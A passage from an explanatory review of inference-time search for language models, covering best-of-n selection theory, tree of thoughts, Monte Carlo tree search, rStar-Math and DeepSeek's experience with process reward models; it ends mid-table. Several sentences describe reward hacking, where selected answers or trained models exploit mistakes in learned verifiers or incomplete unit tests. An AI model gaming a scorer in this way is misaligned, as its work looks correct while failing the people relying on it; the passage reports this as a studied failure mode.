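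In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) develop a general theory of this problem. They ask how close a selection method can get to some target policy, meaning a better way of answering, when it has only samples from the base model and an imperfect score. (Here "base model" means whichever model supplies the samples, including a tuned one.) The answer depends on two quantities.

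The reward error, ε², is the average squared difference between the learned score and the true reward, over single draws from the base model. In the example it is about 0.001. Coverage, C, describes how much of the target's behavior the base model already produces, with a higher number meaning worse coverage. It is the ratio of the target's probability for an answer to the base model's, averaged over the target's answers. If the target always gives right answers and the base model does so 10% of the time, C is 10.

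Huang and colleagues first prove a limit on every method. Whatever the method, there are cases in which its average true reward falls short of the target's by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 25 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. It can be this large because ε² is an average over the base model's answers, so all of the error could fall on answers that are rare in the base model but 25 times as common in the target. More sampling can't help, because the score doesn't contain the missing information.

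For best-of-n, they prove that the shortfall is at most about

C/n + √(n × ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The C/n part is the risk that the batch contains nothing good, and it shrinks as n grows. The √(n × ε²) part is the damage from reward errors. It grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so a rare error can count up to n times as much. The best n balances the two, but even then the shortfall can be proportional to ε^(2/3), where the general limit is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly for every choice of n.

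The trouble is that n does two jobs. Raising it gives the program more good answers to choose from, but it also makes the selection more extreme. The algorithm Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two with a second setting, β:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. Choose the cutoff λ so that the weights average 1.
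3. Go through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The weight is how many times likelier the answer is than in a single draw. It rises in proportion to the score, so a slightly higher score brings only a slightly higher weight. Its maximum depends on β and doesn't keep rising with n. The method is pessimistic in that it discounts a high score on a rare answer.

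In the example, setting β to 0.1 gives right answers a weight of about 9.9, the quirky answer 10 and all other wrong answers zero. The program then returns a right answer about 99% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't lower this figure. Huang and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen β, the algorithm matches the general limit up to a constant factor. But the ideal β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

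They tested both methods on the GSM8K problems, using several language models and four reward models. For each problem, they generated about 20,000 answers and repeatedly drew batches from them. The table shows how accuracy changed relative to a single draw for two of the language models, with batches of 8,192 answers.

| Language model | Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
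| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Armo-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Armo-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-n produced worse answers than no selection, and the pessimistic algorithm prevented this. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n roughly matched or beat the pessimistic algorithm, and it was clearly better for Mistral-7B with Armo-RM. The choice of reward model mattered much more than the choice of algorithm.

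The comparison also favors the pessimistic algorithm, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but left n at 8,192. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed about equally. They suspect this is because each answer is either right or wrong. Their theory implies that a well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal in that case.

### When only winning counts

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier theory measures the wrong thing for most open-ended tasks. (Block is also an author of the earlier paper.) People can say which of two conversations or poems they prefer, but nobody observes a true numerical reward for either. Developers train reward models on those preferences, and evaluators often report how often one system beats another. Squared error is also an awkward measure of a score that only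 ranks answers, because doubling every score changes the error without changing which answer wins.

They therefore replace both measures. They measure success by win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the base model. They measure reward error by how often the learned score and the true preference disagree about two random draws, with a disagreement about a tie counting as half. They then prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other method that uses only samples and scores can guarantee a much better win rate.

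The two papers are consistent with each other. The difficult cases for expected reward involve rare answers whose very large true rewards are not reflected in the learned score. Missing such an answer lowers expected reward a lot but hardly affects the win rate, because an answer counts as one win whether it is slightly better or far better than its competitor. Sriraman and Block also prove that the pessimistic algorithm can do much worse than the best alternative when the goal is to win comparisons.

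Sriraman and Block agree with Huang and colleagues that too large an n does harm, but offer a simpler remedy. The program picks at random from a fixed top fraction of the answers instead of returning the highest-scoring one. In the quirky-answer example, picking from the top 50 of 1,000 answers succeeds about 98% of the time, compared with 37% for the single highest score. The fraction still needs tuning, but drawing more samples no longer causes overoptimization. Sriraman and Block give proofs but no experiments, so it remains to be seen how much this helps with real reward models.

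The results support plain best-of-n for many ordinary uses, provided that somebody tunes n. For right-or-wrong questions, tuned best-of-n is close to optimal by either measure. For open-ended writing, the choice depends on the goal. A company that wants users to prefer its answers slightly more often has little reason to use anything more complicated. A novelist looking for one extraordinary paragraph cares how good the winner is, so the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues found are more relevant. A reward model might also fail to recognize such a paragraph.

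Tuning n still requires some human work. The learned score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall, so it can't show when to stop increasing n. Someone has to check the winners at different values of n against human judgments or known answers. This check gives only an average, and Huang and colleagues note that the safe value may differ from prompt to prompt.

### Exact checks and current use

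With an exact verifier, more attempts keep improving the odds of success. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, at least one of 100 attempts is right about 63% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 is right more than 99.99% of the time. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs will pick out a valid one however many invalid ones come with it. With Cobbe and colleagues' learned verifier, however, accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, which they attribute to solutions that happened to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

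Many checks fall between the two. Unit tests, for example, apply exact rules, but the rules may be incomplete. If one program in 1,000 passes every test but has a serious bug, a large search may return such a program, especially if correct programs are even rarer. An exact check is therefore safe only to the extent that it covers what the user wants.

Developers now routinely use repeated sampling to build models. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 in 2023 on answers chosen by best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that developers now widely use such methods in the later training stages of leading models, and cite DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and Qwen2.5. Researchers have also begun to train models specifically to do well when a program picks the best of several answers.

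Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, so they spend their extra computation on one long answer instead of many short ones. But Sriraman and Block point out that the reinforcement learning used to train these models still depends on drawing many answers in parallel. During training, the model attempts the same problem several times, a checker or reward model scores the attempts, and the training program makes the more successful ones more likely.

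## Tree of thoughts: the model judges its own partial work

Best-of-n generates a complete answer even when the first line already contains a fatal mistake. Tree of thoughts, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in May 2023, evaluates partial answers. A program prompts a language model for several possible next steps, prompts the same model to rate how promising each one is, and continues from the best. This needs no reward model or further training because the same model, given different prompts, both proposes and rates the steps. Yao and colleagues took the idea of searching through partial solutions from AI research of the 1950s.

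### Four design choices

Yao and colleagues call the text between branch points a "thought", and anyone building such a tree has to decide how long each thought should be. It should be short enough for the model to write several good and different versions, but long enough for it to judge whether the thought helps. A single token is usually too short to judge. In their experiments, a thought was one equation, one crossword word or one short writing plan.

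The program can generate candidates in two ways. It can run the same prompt several times and collect independent samples, which works well for longer thoughts, such as a plan, because two samples rarely match. For short thoughts, independent samples would contain many repeats, so the program prompts the model to list different next steps in a single answer.

To have the model judge candidates, the program can show it one partial solution at a time and ask for a score from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "likely" or "impossible". It can also show all the candidates together and have the model vote for the most promising, which is easier when quality is hard to put on a scale, as with the coherence of a story. Either way, the program usually asks several times and combines the replies into a rough estimate of value. This takes a few short requests instead of many complete drafts.

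The last choice is the order of the search. Breadth-first search, which in this form is also called beam search, extends every partial solution it has kept by one step, judges the new ones, and keeps the best b, where b is the breadth. It never returns to a candidate it has dropped. Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it ends or the model judges it hopeless, then goes back to try the next option. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, finds that later systems tend to use best-first search for shallow problems with fixed rules. Best-first search always extends the most promising partial solution found so far. For problems that need many steps, later systems tend to use depth-first search or Monte Carlo tree search, which learns from completed attempts.

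### One puzzle, step by step

In the Game of 24, the player makes 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Each equation replaces two numbers with their result, so three equations leave a single number.

Yao and colleagues had the model judge each candidate three times. Their code gives 20 points for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0.001 for "impossible", and adds up the points from the three verdicts. The table uses invented verdicts to show how a search with a breadth of two might go.

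| Step | Equation | Numbers left | Verdicts | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, likely | 41 | kept |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, likely, likely | 22 | kept |
| 1 | 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | likely, likely, likely | 3 | dropped |
| 1 | 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | likely, likely, likely | 3 | dropped |
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, three times | 0.003 | dropped |
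| 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure, three times | 60 | kept |
| 2 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure, three times | 60 | kept |
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible, three times | 0.003 | dropped |
| 2 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | impossible, three times | 0.003 | dropped |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | sure, three times | 60 | kept |

The model then combines the three equations into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

The judge made two mistakes in the first step. It gave the same score to 3, 4 and 9, which can reach 24 as 4 × (9 − 3), and to 4, 9 and 23, which can't. These mistakes did no harm because two better candidates took the available places. With a breadth of one, the search would have failed if the judge had wrongly rated 10 + 13 = 23 as "sure" three times, because that step would have replaced 13 − 9 = 4.

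### The 2023 experiments

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a list ordered from easy to hard by how long people take to solve them. They compared tree of thoughts with direct answers and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps in a single pass.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
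| Majority vote among 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, breadth one | 45% |
| Tree, breadth five | 74% |

"Best of 100" counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 chains is right, so it assumes an exact checker. The tree with a breadth of one came close to that score guided only by the model's own judgment.

About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation. The failures also clustered on particular puzzles. If every puzzle had a 4% chance of success per chain, 100 chains would have solved 98% of the puzzles, but they solved 49%. So for about half of the puzzles, GPT-4 hardly ever wrote a correct chain in one pass. Tree search is most useful on those puzzles, because it can reject a bad first equation before building on it.

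In the creative writing task, the model received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. It wrote five plans and voted for the best, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. Human judges compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the plain chain's in 21, and found the other 38 similar. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

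However, the judges were some of the paper's authors, and they compared only coherence. GPT-4 also graded the passages out of 10, and a simpler method scored just as well. The tree's passages averaged 7.56, while directly written passages rose from 6.19 to 7.67 when the model revised them. This task is the closest to what Loom users do, but the vote selects only for quality, not for the direction of the text.

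The third task was a set of 20 mini crosswords, each with ten clues and a five-by-five grid. The program searched depth-first, filling in the word the model was most confident about and then having the model check whether each remaining clue still had a possible answer. If the model judged any clue impossible, the program pruned the branch and went back. After at most 100 steps, it submitted the grid from the deepest point it had reached.

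| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |
| Tree, submitting the best grid it visited | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |

Without backtracking, the tree search got only slightly more whole words right than a single chain did. This makes sense for a crossword, where a wrong word puts wrong letters into the words that cross it.

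### How good is the judge?

Pruning helped on average in the crosswords because the program wasted fewer of its 100 steps on hopeless grids. But GPT-4 also rejected correct words. For example, it mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". The search without pruning found complete solutions to four puzzles, including three that the pruned search had missed. But the search without pruning submitted only one of the four, because its rule for choosing the final grid did not select the others. The pruned search had the same weakness. It visited seven correct grids but submitted only four, as the last row of the table shows.

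In the Game of 24, generating good steps seems to matter more than judging them well. When Yao and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 to both generate and judge steps, the tree search solved 19% of the puzzles. It solved 31% when GPT-4 judged the steps GPT-3.5 generated, and 64% when GPT-4 generated the steps and GPT-3.5 judged them.

In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with open models of different sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B).

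| Model writing the steps | Chain of thought, no tree | Tree, 2B judge | Tree, 8B judge | Tree, 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 70B | 10.4% | 10.8% | 33.4% | 33.8% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the generator matters more and recommend pairing a large generator with a small judge. This fits the comparison between the 8B and 70B judges, but going from the 2B judge to the 8B judge tripled the success rate. They also tried simulated judges whose accuracy they could set, and success kept rising with accuracy. So a better judge would help a lot, but the 70B model was not a much better judge than the 8B model of the same kind. They also discuss earlier work by Ziru Chen and others, who found that tree search beats re-ranking complete answers only if the judge is at least 90% accurate.

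GPT-4 fell slightly short of that level even on finished answers, which should be easier to judge than partial ones. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had it check 4,100 proposed solutions to the Game of 24. It was right 87% of the time, rejecting 20.7% of the correct answers and accepting 10.4% of the wrong ones. Sometimes it calculated that an expression equaled 24 and still marked the expression wrong.

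When correct answers are rare, a judge with these error rates accepts more wrong answers than correct ones. If five answers in 100 are correct, it accepts about four of them and about ten wrong ones. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 criticize and revise its own answers in a loop, its success rate fell from 5% to 3%. Sampling up to 25 answers and checking them with an exact program solved 42% of the same 100 puzzles that Yao and colleagues used.

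Tree search is probably less affected by a mediocre judge because the model judges each candidate three times and the search keeps five candidates, so one bad judgment rarely decides the outcome. Candidates near the end are also easy to judge, as with the numbers 4 and 6 in the example.

### Costs and reruns

With a breadth of five, the tree search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, roughly 80 times as many as a single chain and slightly fewer than 100 chains produced. It still cost more than the 100 chains (74 cents versus 47 at 2023 prices) because every request for candidates or verdicts also included instructions and examples.

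In *Framework of Thoughts*, Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) rebuilt the tree with the newer and cheaper GPT-4o. When requests ran one at a time, each puzzle took 13 minutes and cost 29.6 cents. Much of that time and expense was avoidable, since different branches often lead to the same numbers and many requests don't depend on each other. Reusing earlier replies and sending requests in parallel cut the time to 22 seconds and the cost to 16.1 cents.

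The success rate has varied a lot between versions. Fricke and colleagues solved 63% of the original 100 puzzles, or 66% after tuning the settings, while *MDToC* (2025) reports 88% for a tree with the same model. That gap is too large to be chance, so it must come from differences in the prompts, settings or choice of puzzles. The original team's rerun scored 69% instead of 74%, according to SourcePulse's *tree-of-thought-llm by princeton-nlp*, a difference that chance could explain with 100 puzzles.

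### Caterpillar of Thoughts

A breadth of five means developing many branches that the program later drops. Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, prove that an ideal search would need almost no branching. In their model, the program can return to any partial text it has already seen and draw a new next step from it. The aim is to reach a solution in as few draws as possible. Let O(x) be the average number of draws that the best possible strategy needs from a partial text x. The optimal algorithm is then very simple:

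1. Draw a next step from the current text x.
2. If the new text has a lower O than x, make it the current text.
3. Otherwise discard it and draw from x again.

The resulting tree is a single path with discarded steps branching off it. The proof relies on the fact that having several partial texts is worth no more than having the best one. If the best plan after a draw is to go back to an older text, the program could have worked from that text in the first place and skipped the draw.

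The values of O follow from a formula in which the sum covers only the next texts y that are better than x:

O(x) = (1 + Σ P(x → y) × O(y)) / P(drawing a better text)

In the earlier example, a model writes 20 random binary digits and must produce only zeros. O is 1/0.5 = 2 with one digit left, (1 + 0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 4 with two left, and 40 at the start, the same figure as before.

The proof assumes that O is known exactly, but in practice the program has to get estimates of it from the language model. Azarmehr and colleagues show that random noise in the estimates is manageable, because the program can query the model repeatedly and average the replies. But if the errors can follow any pattern, even small ones can make the number of draws grow exponentially. Some of a language model's errors are probably of this more harmful kind. For example, a model that hasn't learned the word "agend" will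 tend to reject it every time, so averaging won't correct the error.

For this reason, the version they tested departs from a strict caterpillar and chooses among all the partial solutions seen so far, so it can recover from an early mistake. The choice is random but strongly favors the highest-rated ones. With GPT-4, this version solved 81% of the 100 puzzles using an average of 15,300 tokens, counting prompts and replies. The original tree solved 74% with 19,200.

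The saving in tokens is plausible, since the new program stops as soon as it finds a solution, while the breadth-first tree has to finish every level. The higher success rate is less convincing, because Azarmehr and colleagues ran their program twice on each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if either run succeeded, and a difference of seven puzzles in 100 could be chance. On the crosswords, their method got 50% of the words right, compared with 39.5% for a tree limited to 20 steps and 60% for the original tree with 100 steps.

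### Novelty-based pruning

In the worked puzzle, both surviving branches arrived at the numbers 4 and 6, so the second added nothing. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, try to prevent this waste by pruning partial solutions that are not new.

Hamm and Ajanovic adapt a method from classical planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. The method describes each state as a set of facts. A state's novelty is the size of the smallest combination of its facts that has never been true at once before. If the red block is on the table for the first time, the state has a novelty of 1. If the red block has been on the table before, and the blue block has been on the green one, but never both at once, the novelty is 2. The planner prunes every state whose novelty is above a chosen limit. They calculated that in the Game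 of 24 a limit of 3 or less is always enough to find a solution, and that a planner could prune about 88% of the states.

Ordinary text isn't a list of facts, so their program prompts the language model for a yes-or-no judgment on whether a new state is novel compared with the earlier ones. They tested this with Qwen3 14B, a small model that can reason at length before answering, on two standard planning problems: Blocksworld, which involves stacking blocks, and Logistics, which involves delivering packages by truck and plane. The table gives results for depth-first search with the model's reasoning turned on.

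| Problem | Tree without pruning | Tree with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 47 of 50 solved, 330,000 tokens | 42 of 50 solved, 18,000 tokens |
| Logistics | 47 of 50 solved, 69,000 tokens | 48 of 50 solved, 9,000 tokens |

These savings are very large, but pruning also caused a few failures in Blocksworld. On competition mathematics, it saved no tokens, because the extra questions used as many as the discarded branches would have. In one Blocksworld setup with the reasoning turned off, pruning more than doubled token use.

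The model was also doing something simpler than judging novelty as planners define it. It was very good at recognizing duplicate states, but when Hamm and Ajanovic gave it 50 states that the classical rule would prune for other reasons, it got at most one right. Where states have a fixed format, an ordinary program could find the duplicates with very little compute.

### Do reasoning models still need a tree?

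Hamm and Ajanovic mention that GPT-5 solved all of their Blocksworld problems without a tree. Models trained to reason at length already do some searching inside a single continuation. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) converts such reasoning texts into trees and finds repeated backtracking on mathematics problems, several parallel attempts on programming problems, and little branching on science questions. The model controls when to branch and stop, whereas most tree-of-thoughts programs take a fixed number of steps. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) criticizes this because it can lead to too much or too little reasoning.

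A model that searches within a single text can stop too early. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 on hard Game of 24 puzzles without a tree. o1 solved only 27%, and it most often failed by wrongly concluding that no solution existed. A program that keeps a list of untried branches wouldn't stop so early. A few months later, *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) reported 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard set and 22% for OpenAI's o3. Much stronger models have since come out, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do without a tree.

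The evidence on adding an outer tree to a reasoning model is mixed. In the Blocksworld tests, Qwen3 14B solved 23 of 50 problems alone with its reasoning turned on, and 47 with a tree. The comparison favors the tree, though, because Hamm and Ajanovic gave the tree only problems with short solutions and added a hand-written example to its prompt. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models' accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam search widened. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam was wider than two.

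Tree search has a clearer benefit when the model is small and a separately trained scorer evaluates its steps. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that, with beam search and a learned step-by-step scorer, a model with 3 billion parameters reached about the same accuracy as one with 32 billion on three sets of mathematics problems. For the strongest reasoning models, there is little evidence so far that a tree search relying on the model's own evaluations is worth the extra computation. Such a search does record which branches the program extended and which it dropped, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as an advantage because people can inspect the search.

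## Monte Carlo tree search over continuations

Tree of thoughts depends on a language model's first evaluation of unfinished text, whereas Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) revises its scores each time it follows a branch further. If an opening looks good but keeps leading to bad endings, its score falls and the program moves on to other openings. Researchers developed the method for games in 2006. It later became a central part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi.

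### The four phases

The program starts with a tree that contains only the prompt. It then repeats four phases, which together make up one simulation, until its budget runs out:

1. Selection. Starting from the prompt, the program picks a branch at each branch point until it reaches a text with no continuations yet.
2. Expansion. The language model writes one or more continuations of that text, and the program adds them to the tree.
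3. Evaluation. The program estimates how good the new text is. It can do a rollout, which means letting the model continue to the end and scoring the result, or it can use a trained value model that scores the text as it stands.
4. Backing up. The program adds the result to the running average of every branch on the path back to the prompt, and raises each of their visit counts by one.

The selection phase needs a rule for choosing between branches that have done well and branches the program has hardly tried. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for language models, which picks the branch with the highest value of

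Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the branch's average result so far, and P is the probability the language model assigns to the branch. "Visits" is the number of simulations that went through this branch, and "total visits" is the number that went through all the branches at this branch point. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and a branch point has three continuations:

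| Branch | P | Visits | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The program follows the second branch, and this time the result is only 0.1, which lowers the branch's average to (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5. With nine total visits, the three scores are now 0.76, 0.73 and 0.30, so the next simulation goes back to the first branch. If the first two branches keep averaging 0.5, the program won't try the third until about 40 visits.

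An older rule called UCT leaves out P and replaces the second term with c × √(ln(total visits)/visits). This gives an unvisited branch an unlimited bonus, so the program tries every branch once before revisiting any. That is practical with three branches but wastes computation with 50, most of which the model assigns low probability.

When the simulations end, an AlphaZero-style program usually commits to the branch with the most visits, because a high average from one or two visits may be luck. It then starts a new search from there. Other programs return the highest-scoring complete answer in the tree.

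### From board games to text

The rules of Go define the legal moves and the winner. Text has no such rules, so a programmer has to decide what counts as a move, which of the endless possible moves to consider, and where the values come from.

Single tokens make poor moves because even a short solution would be hundreds of moves deep. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) ends a move at each line break, which makes the tree much shallower but gives each branch point far more possible moves. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems at the other extreme, where each node is a complete solution and each move rewrites it.

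A program can also use the model's uncertainty to decide where to branch. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that compares the model's uncertainty over the next few tokens with its uncertainty over the preceding text, and creates a branch point if uncertainty has risen enough. This is similar to the adaptive branching that Reynolds and McDonell built for writers in 2021.

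The simplest way to handle the endless possible continuations is to sample a fixed number at each branch point and ignore the rest. But if none of them is good, more simulations below that point won't help. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) adds an extra option to every branch point, "write another continuation here", which the search can choose instead of an existing branch. Its score is the average value of the existing continuations plus their variance, multiplied by the share of the budget that remains. If two continuations have values of 0.9 and 0.1, the option starts with a score of 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66. If both have a value of 0.5, it starts with 0.5. So the search tends to add continuations where the existing ones differ a lot, and does so less as the budget runs down.

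Two continuations can also be the same move in different words. In a mathematics problem described by Zhang and colleagues, the program had visited one branch eight times and two others once each. One of the two was a rewording of the first branch and the other used a different method, but UCT treated them as equally unexplored. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that if every inferior idea comes in m equivalent wordings, the program eventually loses m times as much reward to exploration.

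Their remedy is to estimate how often the program has seen similar text. Each time the language model processes a token during the search, the program pairs the model's internal representation with a new string of random +1s and −1s, and trains a small network to predict the string from the representation. The best prediction is the average of all the strings paired with that representation. After n occurrences, the average square of the prediction's entries is about 1/n, so a value of 0.01 means about 100 occurrences. Similar texts have similar representations, so rewordings of the same text are counted together.

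Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.8 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.7 for a 4-billion-parameter one when they answered questions using these counts instead of ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues had also trained both models with these counts, so the gain may be smaller for a model trained without them.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

An outcome reward model scores finished answers, while a process reward model scores each step, so the program can judge a branch without completing it. If the third line of a ten-line solution contains an arithmetic mistake, a good process reward model gives that line a low score before the program generates the rest. An outcome reward model can only score the finished solution, and a low score doesn't show where the mistake is.

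Training a process reward model requires labels for individual steps. Writing them by hand is slow and expensive, especially for advanced mathematics. Rollouts are cheaper and need only the correct final answer. A program completes the solution several times from a step and counts how many completions are right. If seven of eight are right after the second step and only one of eight after the third, the third step probably contains a mistake. MCTS produces such labels as a by-product, because the Q of a step is the average result of the attempts that went through it.

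These labels measure the model's chance of finishing correctly, which is not quite the same as the step's validity. A valid step can score low because it leads to algebra the model can't do, and an invalid one can score high if a later mistake cancels it out. The labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from eight completions is typically off by about 18 percentage points.

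### RAP, LATS and rStar-Math

Two systems from 2023 applied this kind of search to language models. RAP used one model both to propose steps and to predict the situation and reward that would follow each step. LATS extended the search to agents that take actions and observe the results.

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025) reported much stronger results with small models. The system, built at Microsoft Research Asia, uses one model to write solutions and another to score the steps. Each step consists of an explanation and Python code that carries it out, and the system discards any step whose code fails to run. This is a partial check, since code can run without errors and still do the wrong calculation.

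Guan and colleagues thought the rollout labels could separate good steps from bad ones but were too unreliable to use as exact scores. For each step, they took the two candidates with the highest Q and the two with the lowest, provided that the high-Q candidates led to a right answer and the low-Q candidates to a wrong one. They trained a scoring model, which they call a process preference model, to prefer the high-Q candidates, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as for ordinary reward models.

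They repeated the process four times on 747,000 mathematics problems, training both models on the results of each round's search. The share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% in the first round to 90% in the fourth. They checked 20 of the problems still unsolved by hand and found that 19 had wrong answers in the dataset.

The table shows the effects of training and search separately for the 7-billion-parameter model. MATH is a benchmark of competition problems, and the AIME is a harder exam for strong high school students in the United States.

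| Method | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model, one answer | 58.8% | 0% |
| After the four rounds, one answer | 78.4% | 26.7% |
| Same model, best-of-n with an outcome reward model | 82.6% | 26.7% |
| Same model, MCTS with the process preference model | 89.4% | 50.0% |
| Same search, 64 solutions per problem | 90.0% | 53.3% |

The best-of-n row and the first MCTS row use eight solutions per problem on MATH and 16 on AIME. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement on MATH came from training, and search added 11 percentage points. On AIME, training and search contributed about equally.

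It is less clear how much of the last gain comes from the tree. The best-of-n comparison changes both the search method and the reward model, and Guan and colleagues did not report best-of-n with the process preference model. The base model is also a low starting point. Its developers' own tuned version scored 82.6% on MATH, and 88.4% with best-of-eight and a much larger reward model, one point below the tree search with eight solutions. On AIME, the same setup solved 26.7% of problems compared with 50% for the tree search, a difference of seven problems out of 30. On the easy GSM8K problems, it scored 97.9% compared with 95.0% for the tree search. The tree therefore seems to help most on hard problems.

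### DeepSeek's negative result

In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried MCTS and process reward models while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and that neither had worked well for large-scale training.

Its researchers had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched for answers using a value model, trained both models on the results, and repeated the cycle. They blamed the failure on two differences from board games. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, so they capped the number of continuations at each branch point, but the search could then get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. They also found it hard to train an accurate value model. This was a serious problem because the value model guides every step of the search, and AlphaGo's progress had depended on improving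 its own value model from round to round.

They had similar difficulties with process reward models. In general reasoning, it is often unclear what counts as a single step and whether a given step is correct. Automatic labels may be too inaccurate, and human labeling is hard to scale. A model trained against a learned scorer also learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and retraining the scorer takes more computation.

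*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the simpler method the company used instead. For each question, the model generated 16 complete answers, fixed rules checked the final answers, and the model was trained on the results with reinforcement learning. The version trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME 2024 without tree search, and reached 86.7% with majority voting.

That model was much larger than the ones in *rStar-Math*, so the scores don't show which method is better. A fairer comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on outputs from R1. It solved 55.5% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, slightly more than rStar-Math solved with 64 attempts. But the DeepSeek model had learned from a much stronger model, whereas after the first round rStar-Math's training data came mostly from its own small models.

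DeepSeek found that MCTS could improve answers when paired with a value model that was already trained, and that process reward models were useful for ranking answers. It failed only to get a repeated cycle of search and training to keep improving the model. *rStar-Math* sustained such a cycle for four rounds, but it used mathematics problems with known answers, code to filter the steps, and scores that only had to rank them. DeepSeek wanted a method for reasoning more generally, where these aids are often unavailable.

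### When more search makes answers worse

Later experiments also suggest that inaccurate step scores are a major weakness. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared several methods on 23 sets of math problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a process reward model from the same family.

| Method | Average accuracy |
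|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% |
| Beam search | 71.9% |
| Majority vote among 8 answers | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| At least one of 8 answers right | 79.8% |

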